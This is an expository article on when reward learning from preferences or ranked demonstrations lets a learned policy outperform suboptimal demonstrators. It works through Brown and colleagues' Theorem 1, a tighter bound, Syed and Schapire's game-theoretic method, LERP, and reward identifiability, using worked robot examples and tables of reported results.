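# When learning from preferences can outperform demonstrations: reward accuracy and demonstration suboptimality

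## Demonstrations, preferences and what counts as outperforming

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a skill from examples of someone else performing it. For instance, a technician might steer a robot arm through a task, or contractors might write model answers for a chatbot. Each recorded attempt is a *demonstration*, and whoever or whatever made it is the demonstrator. People can also teach by judging attempts. A *comparison*, or preference, is a judgement that one attempt at a task is better than another. Giving a comparison takes less skill than giving a demonstration, since many people who can't do a backflip can tell a good one from a bad one.

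Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, say people are often confused about whether a program can become better than the examples it learned from. They write that imitators are meant to replicate the expert and are generally not designed to surpass the expert, though they list some methods that attempt this. One way to surpass the demonstrator is to estimate what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, for example from comparisons, and then train a program to achieve it. How well that works depends on how good the estimate is and how much room the demonstrator left for improvement. It also depends on what "better" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different tests.

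### Policies, rewards and returns

Suppose a robot has to drive from a storeroom to its charging dock. At each moment the robot is in some state (its position) and takes an action (a move of one square). Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, such as −1 for every step that leaves the robot short of the dock and +10 for the step that reaches it. The *return* of an attempt is the total reward it earns. Usually a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps into the future is multiplied by γ^t. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that without discounting, a robot that never stopped would accumulate an infinite return, which would make the goal of a high return meaningless.

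With γ = 0.9, a direct route of three steps has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A detour of five steps has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73 + 0.656 × 10, or about 3.1. A policy's return is the average return over all the attempts it would produce.

The reward in this example is the *true reward*, the function that scores behaviour by what the robot's owners want. The learner never sees it. If the person at the joystick takes the detour every time, and no route is shorter than three steps, the demonstrations fall about 3.1 points short of the best possible return. This shortfall is the *demonstrator gap*, the best achievable return minus the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) define the same quantity for a policy, up to a constant scale, as the maximum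 of r·d′ over all possible d′, minus r·d, where r is the reward and d lists how often the policy visits each state-action pair. They add that methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations typically assume a gap of zero.

### Copying what the demonstrator did

The most direct method is *behavioural cloning*, which turns imitation into supervised prediction (*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, 2024). An engineer splits the demonstrations into state-action pairs and trains a network to predict each action from its state. The training objective is to maximise the product of the probabilities π(a|s) over all the pairs. The trained network is called a *cloned policy*. Developers of language models call the same procedure *supervised fine-tuning*, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

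Clones also make mistakes of their own. Each wrong prediction changes which states the learner meets next, and *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) draws on earlier theory to explain how the resulting losses compound. Even a perfect clone would take the detour every time, because the training objective credits agreement with the recorded actions and has no term for reaching the dock sooner. A clone will therefore usually do about as well as the demonstrator does on average, which is the rule of thumb in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019).

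A clone can outperform a demonstrator whose mistakes are roughly random. Suppose the operator correctly steers straight on at a junction eight times in ten and otherwise slips in some arbitrary direction. A clone that always picks the most likely action goes straight on every time. *Transcendence* (2024) reports this effect in chess models that learned only from players up to a set skill level and came to play above it. The mechanism is low-temperature sampling, which means almost always choosing the move that the model rates most probable. This amounts to a majority vote among the players in the data, which cancels out their individual blunders. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated for this to work. A habitual detour doesn't meet that condition, because it appears in every recording and the clone learns it as the most likely action.

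### Asking what the demonstrator was trying to do

In 2000 Ng and Russell posed a different problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which was to find the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. The estimated reward is called the *learned reward*, and a second stage of ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise it.

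In principle, a learner that infers the objective behind demonstrations is not limited to the behaviour they show. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of a very talented Go player. An algorithm that inferred the player's objective from recorded games could practise towards it and learn how to win from positions that no recorded game contains.

The difficulty is in choosing the reward, which is usually required to make the demonstrations look near-optimal. For the robot, a reward given only for reaching the dock through the side corridor meets that criterion, and a policy that optimises it takes the detour. The central criticism in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) is that a reward that justifies poor demonstrations leads the learner to perform poorly too. A reward of zero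 everywhere also fits, since all behaviour is optimal under it. Ng and Russell had already identified as a key issue that many rewards can fit the same demonstrations.

The classic guarantees are modest for the same reason. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert's level under the expert's unknown reward. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) aims for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) in a class that contains the true one. Meeting that aim guarantees an improvement only where some policy beats the expert under all of those cost functions at once.

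Extra information can make a learned policy less dependent on the quality of the demonstrations. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) used a fixed suboptimal expert, gave its algorithm a prior belief about the cost, and obtained a policy that outperformed the expert. The prior in that test was the true cost, which is about as informative as a prior can be. Kim and colleagues require less information. Someone specifies how suboptimal each demonstrator could be, and the method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Comparisons also provide extra information, and people can supply them quickly.

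### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games by repeatedly asking people to pick the better of two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A network fitted a reward to all the choices so far, and the agent trained on that reward while people compared more clips. On the benchmark tasks, contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, so the method can teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate.

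To turn picks into a reward, the researchers used the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that links scores to the outcomes of pairwise contests. If R(A) is the total learned reward along attempt A, the model gives the probability that a judge prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If the learned reward equals the true one and we leave out the discount, as Christiano and colleagues do for their short clips, the robot's direct route totals 8 and the detour 6. The formula gives e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, so a judge who fits the model picks the direct route about 88 times in 100. Only the difference of 2 matters, so adding 100 to both totals would change nothing. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten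 is a random guess, which would lower 0.88 to 0.84. Training uses the formula to infer the unknown rewards from people's judgements, by adjusting the network until it assigns high probability to the choices they made.

The attempts under comparison can also be the demonstrations themselves. *Ranked demonstrations* are demonstrations ordered from worst to best by a person or an automatic rule, and every unequal pair counts as a comparison. Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, fits a reward to such rankings. The reward has to give higher-ranked attempts higher totals, but it doesn't have to rate any of them as good. Suppose the demonstrations are routes of five, seven and nine steps, with shorter routes ranked higher. A reward that subtracts a fixed amount for every step fits this ranking. It also gives a three-step route a higher total than any of the demonstrations, so an agent that optimises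 it will search for such a route. The all-zero reward is ruled out because it ranks no attempt above another.

This sort of extrapolation can be wrong, though. Suppose the seven-step route also crossed a wet patch of floor, and the nine-step route crossed it twice. A reward that penalizes only wet floor fits the same ranking but doesn't favor three steps over five. We can't tell from the ranking which of the two rewards is right. Kim and colleagues construct datasets on which a ranking-based estimate stays wrong by a fixed margin while the error bound for their own method shrinks towards zero.

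A policy trained from comparisons can therefore fall short for two reasons. The *reward error* is the difference between the true and the learned reward in each state. The *optimisation shortfall* is how far the trained policy falls below the best possible return under the learned reward. Brown, Goo and Niekum proved a bound showing that the policy still outperforms the demonstrator, despite both problems, if the demonstrator gap is large enough.

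### Four tests of "better"

A learner beats the *average demonstration* if its policy's return under the true reward is higher than the mean return of the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum define going beyond the demonstrator this way. A learner beats the *best demonstration* if its return is higher than that of the single best demonstration. This second test compares the learner's average return with the demonstrator's highest, which partly reflects luck and tends to rise as more demonstrations are recorded, even if the demonstrator gets no better. Both tests require someone to score the demonstrations with the true reward. In video games, experimenters can use the game's own score, which is hidden from the learner.

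A learner beats the *demonstrator's own policy* when its average return is higher than the demonstrator's average over all the attempts they would make, including unrecorded ones. Theorists favour this standard. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* measures a learner by the demonstrator's expected return minus the learner's. If the demonstrator is a program, experimenters can measure its expected return by running it as often as they like. With a human demonstrator, they must collect new attempts or use the average return of the recorded ones as an estimate.

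The remaining test compares the policy trained on a learned reward with a *cloned policy* trained on the same demonstrations. Both are programs, so the experimenter can run them in the same environment and score them the same way. If the first policy scores higher, learning a reward and optimising it gained something over copying the demonstrations. This test is important for language models because, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) points out, developers often clone the demonstrations first and then fine-tune the clone on preferences.

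Many tasks have no score. For these, Christiano and colleagues state the goal in ordinary language and ask a person how well the behaviour meets it. Human judges can stand in for the true reward in all four tests, but if they share the blind spots of the people who supplied the comparisons, they will miss the same faults in evaluation that were missed in training.

One set of results shows how much the verdict can depend on which test is used. Brown, Goo and Niekum had ten demonstrations for the Atari game Beam Rider. One method they tried was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to behave in ways that a classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrator's behaviour. GAIL averaged 1,778 points.

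| Test | Score to beat | GAIL, at 1,778 |
|---|---|---|
| Average demonstration | 1,524 | passes |
| Best demonstration | 2,216 | fails |
| Demonstrator's own policy | unknown; the recordings suggest about 1,524 | probably passes |
| Cloned policy | 1,269 | passes |

Even the win over the average demonstration is narrow. The score of 1,778 is the average of twenty plays from the best of three training runs, with a standard deviation of 787. If that is the standard deviation across the twenty plays, the standard error of the average is about 176 points, compared with a winning margin of 254.

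The baselines rank differently on Pong, where the demonstrations averaged 3.7 points, with a best of 14, and the clone averaged 8.6. A learner that scored 6 would have beaten the average demonstration but lost to the clone. An experimenter who compared it only with the demonstrations would have missed that copying them did better.

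## A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues, whose paper supplied the Beam Rider and Pong scores, worked out how large a demonstrator gap is enough to make up for a wrong reward and imperfect optimisation. Their Theorem 1 gives a *sufficient* condition for the learner to beat the average demonstration, so the learner may still do so when the condition doesn't hold.

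### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are numbers computed from the state, such as the distance to the dock or the wetness of the floor. With weights w and features φ(s), the learned reward is R̂(s) = w·φ(s). The absolute values of the weights must sum to at most 1. The features can be activations inside a neural network, so the theorem also covers deep networks with a linear last layer.

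A policy's *feature counts*, Φ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. If a feature is 1 on wet floor and 0 elsewhere, its count is the expected discounted number of steps on wet floor. Because the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, the return under it is the same weighted sum of feature counts, J(π|R̂) = w·Φ(π).

Let R* be the true reward and e(s) = R*(s) − R̂(s) the reward error, which is positive where the learned reward is too low. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward, π̂ the policy that the learner ends up with, and J(D|R*) the average true return of the demonstrations. Then π̂ beats the average demonstration if

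J(π*|R*) − J(D|R*) > ‖Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂)‖∞ + 2‖e‖∞ / (1 − γ).

The left side is the demonstrator gap. The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest absolute value, so ‖Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂)‖∞ is the biggest difference between the two policies in any one feature count, and ‖e‖∞ is the biggest reward error in any state. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, the discounted total of an error of 1 at every step. It equals 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

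### The proof

The proof finds a ceiling on the true return that π̂ loses relative to π*, and then compares that loss with the gap. Substituting R* = R̂ + e splits the loss into a part that depends on features and a part that depends on errors:

J(π*|R*) − J(π̂|R*) = w·(Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂)) + E(π*) − E(π̂).

Here E(π) is the expected discounted sum of the reward errors that policy π meets along its way.

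By Hölder's inequality, the feature term w·(Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂)) is at most the sum of the absolute values of the weights times the largest absolute entry of Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂). That sum is at most 1, so the feature term is at most ‖Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂)‖∞.

For the error part, let e_max and e_min be the highest and lowest reward error in any state. At each step π* meets an error of at most e_max, so E(π*) ≤ e_max/(1 − γ). Likewise π̂ meets an error of at least e_min, so E(π̂) ≥ e_min/(1 − γ). Subtracting gives

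E(π*) − E(π̂) ≤ (e_max − e_min)/(1 − γ) ≤ 2‖e‖∞/(1 − γ),

where the last step holds because both extremes lie between −‖e‖∞ and +‖e‖∞.

Together, these limits show that the loss is no larger than the right side of the theorem. If the demonstrator gap is larger still, then

J(π*|R*) − J(π̂|R*) < J(π*|R*) − J(D|R*),

and cancelling J(π*|R*) leaves J(π̂|R*) > J(D|R*), which is the claim.

The last line of the published appendix has a minus sign before the error term, but the theorem and the preceding line have a plus. The minus must be a mistake, because it would make the condition easier to meet as the reward became less accurate.

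The proof uses the demonstrations only in the last step, so any other standard can replace them. Substituting the return of a cloned policy for J(D|R*) gives a sufficient condition for beating the clone. Substituting the return of the single best demonstration is riskier, because in a game with luck, one lucky attempt can score above the best achievable average. The gap is then negative, and no learner can meet the condition.

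Brown and colleagues also note that the demonstrator and the learner need to share only a state space. Their actions and dynamics can differ because the proof compares the states they visit and the rewards they earn there. For instance, a person could teach a motorised robot by pushing a trolley along a route. The gap would then be measured against the best the robot itself could do.

### Why the feature-count distance is hard to interpret

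The feature-count distance compares π̂ with the truly optimal policy, so an error in the reward can make it large even when the learner optimised that reward perfectly.

Suppose a robot must patrol one of two corridors forever. The true reward per step is 0.50 in the left corridor and 0.49 in the right, but the learned reward swaps these values. With γ = 0.9, and counting from the first step inside, the true return is 5.0 for the left corridor and 4.9 for the right. A robot that perfectly optimises the learned reward patrols the right corridor and loses 0.1 in true return.

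Now suppose each corridor has its own feature, which indicates whether the robot is in that corridor. The optimal policy has feature counts of 10 and 0, and the robot's policy has 0 and 10, so the distance between them is 10. Theorem 1 requires a demonstrator gap above 10 + 2 × 0.01/0.1 = 10.2. If no reward is negative, the gap can't exceed 5, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this robot, even though it earns 98% of the best possible return.

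The reward error of 0.01 causes the whole distance of 10 and is then counted again in the error term. A robot with a perfect reward would have the same distance if its training had stalled in the right corridor, so an engineer can't tell from the distance whether to fix the reward or the training. The distance also depends on the units of the features, since doubling every feature and halving every weight doubles the distance without changing the learned reward.

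### A cleaner bound

Changing one step of the proof gives a better condition. The feature part of the loss, w·(Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂)), equals J(π*|R̂) − J(π̂|R̂), which is how much better π* scores than π̂ under the *learned* reward. Since π* cannot score higher under the learned reward than the best policy for that reward, the feature part is at most the optimisation shortfall.

For the patrolling robot, the feature part is 4.9 − 5.0 = −0.1. Hölder's inequality discards the sign and the tiny difference between the weights, and replaces −0.1 with 10.

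If the rest of the proof stays the same and the tighter of the two limits on the error part is kept, the learner beats the demonstrations whenever

demonstrator gap > optimisation shortfall + (e_max − e_min)/(1 − γ).

This version doesn't use features, so the learned reward can take any form. It also separates reward error from poor optimisation. The true return of π̂ is also guaranteed to be at least the best possible return minus the right side of the condition. For the patrolling robot, the shortfall is 0 and the errors are +0.01 and −0.01, so the guaranteed return is 5.0 − 0.02/0.1 = 4.8, compared with an actual return of 4.9.

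### A worked example

Let γ be 0.9, the best possible return 10, and the average return of the demonstrations 6, which makes the gap 4. A return of 10 corresponds to a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.1 and training ends 0.5 short of the best return under it. The errors lie between −0.1 and +0.1, so they can lower the return by at most 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. Adding the shortfall gives a total loss of at most 2.5, which is less than the gap, so the learner's return is at least 7.5.

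| Largest reward error | Average demonstration | Gap | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed return | Sure to beat the demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | yes |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | no |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | no |

With an error of 0.25, the guaranteed return drops to 4.5, below the demonstrations. If the error stays as it was but the demonstrations average 9, the learner could still lose 2.5 points, and there is only 1 point of room for improvement. The largest tolerable error is 0.175 when the demonstrations average 6, and 0.025 when they average 9. A learner therefore needs a much more accurate reward to beat better demonstrators.

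These facts alone cannot guarantee a true return above 7.5. Suppose each step in the left corridor is truly worth 1.0 but has a learned reward of 0.9, while each step in the right corridor is truly worth 0.75 but has a learned reward of 0.85. Neither error exceeds 0.1. Under the learned reward, the left corridor returns 9 and the right returns 8.5, so a policy stuck in the right corridor has a shortfall of 0.5, and its true return is 7.5. With errors of 0.25, the same construction gives a true return of 4.5, which is below the demonstrations' average of 6.

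The guarantee improves if the errors all have the same sign. If the learned reward is too low by between 0 and 0.1 everywhere, the spread is 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the guaranteed return rises to 8.5.

### Habitual losses and one-off mistakes

The error term grows with the length of the task, so the demonstrator gap must also grow for the guarantee to hold on longer tasks. Whether the gap grows depends on how the demonstrator falls short.

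A demonstrator who works too slowly loses reward at every step. If the loss is 0.4 per step, the gap is 4 at γ = 0.9 and 40 at γ = 0.99. The return that a 0.1 reward error can lose also grows, from 2 to 20. With the shortfall still at 0.5, the condition holds in both cases (4 > 2.5 and 40 > 20.5). If we ignore the shortfall, the horizon cancels out, and the learner beats the demonstrator if the demonstrator's average loss per step is larger than the spread of the reward error.

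By contrast, a demonstrator who loses 4 points through one mistake at the start and then performs perfectly has a gap of 4 at either discount. The learner is guaranteed to outperform this demonstrator at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99, where the largest reward error would have to fall from 0.1 to below 0.0175 to restore the guarantee. In a long task, the reward has to be very accurate before the learner can reliably outperform someone who makes only a few mistakes.

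Some of the pessimism that comes from a long horizon disappears when attempts have a natural end. If every attempt ends within seven steps and both rewards are zero afterwards, the factor at γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁶, or about 5.2, instead of 10.

### Rewards that fail the test and still work

Both conditions are sufficient, and it is easy to build learned rewards that violate them and still train an excellent policy.

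If the learned reward for the patrolling robot is 3 too high in every state, then at γ = 0.9 every policy's return goes up by 30, and the best policy stays the best. Theorem 1 would still require a gap above 60. The cleaner bound handles this case correctly because the highest and lowest errors are both −3, so their difference is zero.

The constant is harmless only because the patrol never ends. The charging robot from the first section earns −1 per step and +10 for docking, which ends the attempt. If the learned reward adds 4 to each of these, the robot gets 3 per step and 14 for docking. A direct three-step route returns 3 + 2.7 + 11.34, or about 17, while wandering forever returns 30, so a robot that optimises this reward never docks. The error is −4 on each step and 0 after docking, so the cleaner bound allows a loss of up to 40 points and correctly gives no guarantee.

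If the learned reward is five times the true one, it ranks all policies correctly. But with true rewards between 0 and 1, the errors run from −4 to 0, and the cleaner bound allows for a loss of 40, even though no two policies' true returns can differ by more than 10. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the same observation to criticise plain distances between rewards. Rewards that rank all policies identically can be arbitrarily far apart, while a tiny reward and its negative can be arbitrarily close and rank policies in reverse.

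A reversed reward is not a counterexample to the theorem, though. If the true reward varies by only 0.01 between states, the demonstrator gap at γ = 0.9 is at most 0.1. The error between this reward and its negative varies by 0.02, which allows a loss of up to 0.2 in return. This exceeds the gap, so the condition fails, as it should. Shrinking the true reward doesn't change this, because the gap shrinks along with the error.

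Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also cite a result that two rewards order all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ only by some combination of three changes: multiplying by a positive constant, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, and *potential shaping*. Shaping attaches a number h(s) to every state and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to each move from s to s′. Along any path these additions cancel except for −h at the starting state, which no policy can influence.

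Adding a constant is potential shaping with the same potential h in every state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require h to be zero in states where an attempt ends, which explains why the constant did no harm on patrol but ruined the charging robot's behavior.

These equivalences strengthen the cleaner bound. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies, so the condition needs to hold for only one version of the learned reward, with the shortfall converted to that version's scale. For example, dividing the rescaled reward by five reduces its error to zero.

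The bound uses the largest reward error over all states, including those the robot never visits. If the learned reward is 50 too high in a locked storeroom, the bound on the loss is at least 500 points at γ = 0.9, even though the robot can't get in. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons between complete attempts can determine the reward of such unreachable moves. This doesn't prevent the robot from finding a good policy in the same environment.

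A room that the robot could enter but that no demonstrator did is more dangerous. Setting the learned reward too low there does no harm if the best policy never enters the room, but if the reward is too high, training will probably discover the room and send the robot in. In the first equation of the proof, the loss depends only on the reward errors along the paths of π* and π̂. It grows when the learned reward is too low along π*'s path or too high along π̂'s. The theorem uses the worst case because we can't know in advance where π̂ will go, and optimisation favours places with inflated rewards.

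The theorem therefore guarantees a better policy but not a correct reward, a limitation that Kim and colleagues point out. Their own theory concerns the reward, and it bounds how far the ideal policy could fall short under any reward that fits the demonstrators' suboptimality limits. With rewards scaled to sum to 1, the shortfall is at most the distance between the ideal policy's visiting frequencies and some blend of the demonstrators' frequencies, plus the same blend of their suboptimality limits. Another of their theorems needs no near-optimal demonstrator, provided that the demonstrators together rule out every badly wrong reward.

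Those results alone don't guarantee that a trained policy beats any demonstrator. A constant reward, under which all behaviour is optimal, always satisfies Kim and colleagues' constraints. They acknowledge this ambiguity and add rules for choosing among the rewards that satisfy the constraints.

### Knowing only which features are good

A learner can sometimes improve on a demonstrator without estimating the reward accurately. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) assume only that someone knows which features are good and which are bad. They define each feature so that more of it is better, which makes every weight zero or positive, but they leave the values of the weights unknown.

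Suppose a demonstrator has feature counts of 3 for speed and 4 for safety, and another policy has 5 and 5. If the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, the other policy is always better by between 1 and 2 points. A policy with counts of 8 and 3.5 is not guaranteed to be better, since it would be worse by half a point if only safety mattered.

Syed and Schapire turn this idea into a game. The learner chooses a policy ψ, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights w that make the learner look worst against the demonstrator. The value of the game is

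v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·Φ(ψ) − w·Φ(demonstrator)].

The game's value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent reveals the weights first. The learner can then pick the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator. The value is positive if some policy has higher counts than the demonstrator on every feature.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights on the features. In each round, it finds a near-optimal policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature counts with the demonstrator's, and lowers the weights of the features on which the policy does well, so the features on which it does worse matter more in the next round. The final learner picks one of these policies at random before each attempt. With enough demonstrations and rounds, its true return is at least the demonstrator's return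 plus v*, minus an error that includes 2ε_R/(1 − γ).

That term has the same form as the one in Theorem 1, but ε_R is the largest error left by the *best* non-negative weights. If the features can express the true reward exactly, ε_R is zero, even though the algorithm never learns the true weights.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The features rewarded driving fast, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They compared the method with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which is designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts.

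| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Same algorithm, no demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |

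The projection algorithm reproduced both demonstrators, including their crashes, while the game-based learner improved on both. The game-based learner performed the same with the bad driver as its demonstrator as with no demonstrator, which suggests that its improvement on the bad driver came almost entirely from the features. If the fast driver is always at top speed, no policy can have a higher speed count, so the opponent can put all the weight on speed and v* is zero. The learner still halved the collisions, which is an improvement under any true reward that gives collisions some weight.

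All this depends on knowing whether each feature is good or bad. An engineer who doesn't know can include both the feature and its negative, but Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces v* to zero. The opponent can then put equal weight on each feature and its negative, which gives every policy the same value, and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the demonstrator. Someone therefore has to supply information from outside the demonstrations, in this case one bit per feature to give its sign.

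### A theorem for noisy demonstrators

*Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (Huo, Wang and Xu, 2023) also derives a condition for beating the demonstrations without assuming a linear reward. It models why demonstrators are suboptimal instead of bounding the error in the learned reward.

In the model, the demonstrator misjudges rewards because random noise distorts the apparent reward of every action each time it makes a choice. The noise is independent of the state and action and follows a Gumbel distribution, which is used to model the largest of many random quantities. True rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If the noise in single rewards is approximated as noise in Q*, the demonstrator chooses action a with a probability proportional to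 exp(λQ*(s, a)). A large λ means little noise and few bad choices.

Their theorem guarantees that the learner beats the demonstrations if, from a given state s,

V*(s) − V_D(s) > (2√2 R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √E[A − λB].

The left side is the demonstrator gap from that state. A and B are positive quantities that depend on the state and on Q*, and E averages over the states that the optimal policy visits. Here λ is the learner's, and Huo and colleagues interpret a large λ to mean that the learned reward is close to the true one. The conference paper leaves the proofs to a longer version and gives no explicit formulas for A and B, so the condition is hard to check on a real task.

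The squared factor of 1/(1 − γ) makes the condition demanding. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is about 283 R_max, while no gap can exceed 20 R_max, so the average under the root must be below 0.005 for the condition to hold. At γ = 0.99 it must be below 0.00005. The cleaner bound also doesn't require linearity and has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ), but it requires a limit on the reward error that is absent from Huo and colleagues' theorem.

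The assumption about noise matters even more. If the demonstrator's choices follow the exponential formula, the most common action in every state is the optimal one. The model therefore excludes habitual mistakes such as the detour, and a perfect clone that always took its most likely action would already be optimal.

To apply the theory, Huo and colleagues built a method called LERP. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, runs that policy with increasing amounts of random action, and fits a reward that ranks the less noisy runs higher. These steps follow Brown and colleagues' D-REX, except that LERP gives more weight to pairs of runs with similar noise levels. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents on five simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games.

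LERP had the highest average score of the imitation methods on 10 of the 12 tasks and beat the best demonstration on nine. Across all tasks, its returns were on average 117% above the average demonstration and 86% above the best. It outscored the cloned policy on every task except Ant, a four-legged walking robot, where the clone averaged 697 and LERP 613. On Pong, LERP's lead over the clone was small compared with the variation between trials.

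A learned reward can evidently guide training well past the demonstrations and still be inaccurate on behaviour that is better still. Huo and colleagues checked the learned rewards on new runs by a better agent than the demonstrator. On the one-legged robot Hopper, the correlation between learned and true returns on these runs was −0.62, so the reward tended to rank good behaviour in the wrong order. LERP still scored 2,809 on Hopper, against 973 for the clone. On the two-legged Walker2d, the correlation was −0.12, and LERP surpassed the average demonstration by a wide margin there too.

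None of these experiments tests the theorem's central condition. Huo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't investigate how suboptimal the demonstrations must be for LERP to have an advantage over standard methods.

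## What comparisons reveal about a reward that demonstrations leave open

The condition in the last section guarantees an improvement only if the reward error is small compared with the demonstrator gap. Demonstrations alone can leave that error large, because many rewards explain them equally well. Comparisons rule out some of those rewards, and how many depends heavily on which attempts people compare.

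### Why so many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Theorem 1. A demonstrated policy π is then optimal whenever

w·(Φ(π) − Φ(π′)) ≥ 0 for every other policy π′.

If some weights satisfy these conditions, so do the same weights multiplied by any positive number, and if two sets of weights satisfy them, so does their sum. The rewards that fit therefore form a cone with the all-zero reward at its tip. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) recounts that Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that puts the demonstrated policy as far as possible ahead of the alternatives. This rule gives a definite answer, but the demonstrations contain no evidence that it is the right one.

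The ambiguity gets worse if the demonstrator might be making mistakes. The operator who always steers the robot along the detour may want it to go that way and be driving perfectly. She may want it to dock quickly but not know the short route. She may even want to keep it away from the dock and be very bad at doing so. All three explanations predict the same recordings, so more recordings won't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which Brown and colleagues cite as proof that nobody can recover a suboptimal demonstrator's reward from observations alone. As the paper's title indicates, choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

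Comparisons are also a kind of behaviour, so this difficulty applies to them too. If a judge prefers the direct route, either that route is better or the judge is wrong. The Bradley–Terry model resolves this ambiguity by assuming that judges pick the better attempt more often than not. It is easier to believe that someone can judge a backflip reliably than that they can perform one well, but this is still an assumption, and the learned reward will reflect any consistent bias in the judge's choices.

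An assumption about mistakes can also make demonstrations more informative. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who sees the actions of someone learning a task, but not their rewards. They first assume only that the learner's average loss per step shrinks to zero. The observer can find the best action by copying the learner's most recent action. But for any method of estimating the full reward, there is some learner for whom the average estimation error does not shrink to zero.

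The result changes if the person's choices settle into a known pattern, with each action's probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is its reward and β is a known constant. If the person ends up choosing one action twice as often as another, the first action's reward must be higher by ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then estimate the rewards from how often each action is chosen, provided that the sum of the rewards is known. Mistakes become useful evidence because the formula links the size of a mistake to how often it happens.

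### What the expert never does

A reward can fit all of an expert's choices and still be badly wrong about everything the expert avoids. Castro and colleagues proved this with a three-action example, which Brown and colleagues adapted for their Proposition 1. In a similar example, the robot is at a junction with three doors, which lead to its dock, a cupboard and an open stairwell, and the true rewards are 1, 0 and −100. The expert always chooses the dock. A learned reward of 1 for the dock and 0 for the other two also makes the dock the best choice, so no number of recordings of this expert can rule it out.

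The error does no harm while the dock is open. If someone locks that door, a robot with this reward has no reason to prefer the cupboard to the stairwell. Choosing between them at random gives an average true return of −50, while always choosing the cupboard would give 0. A single comparison ranking the cupboard above the stairwell is enough to rule out this learned reward.

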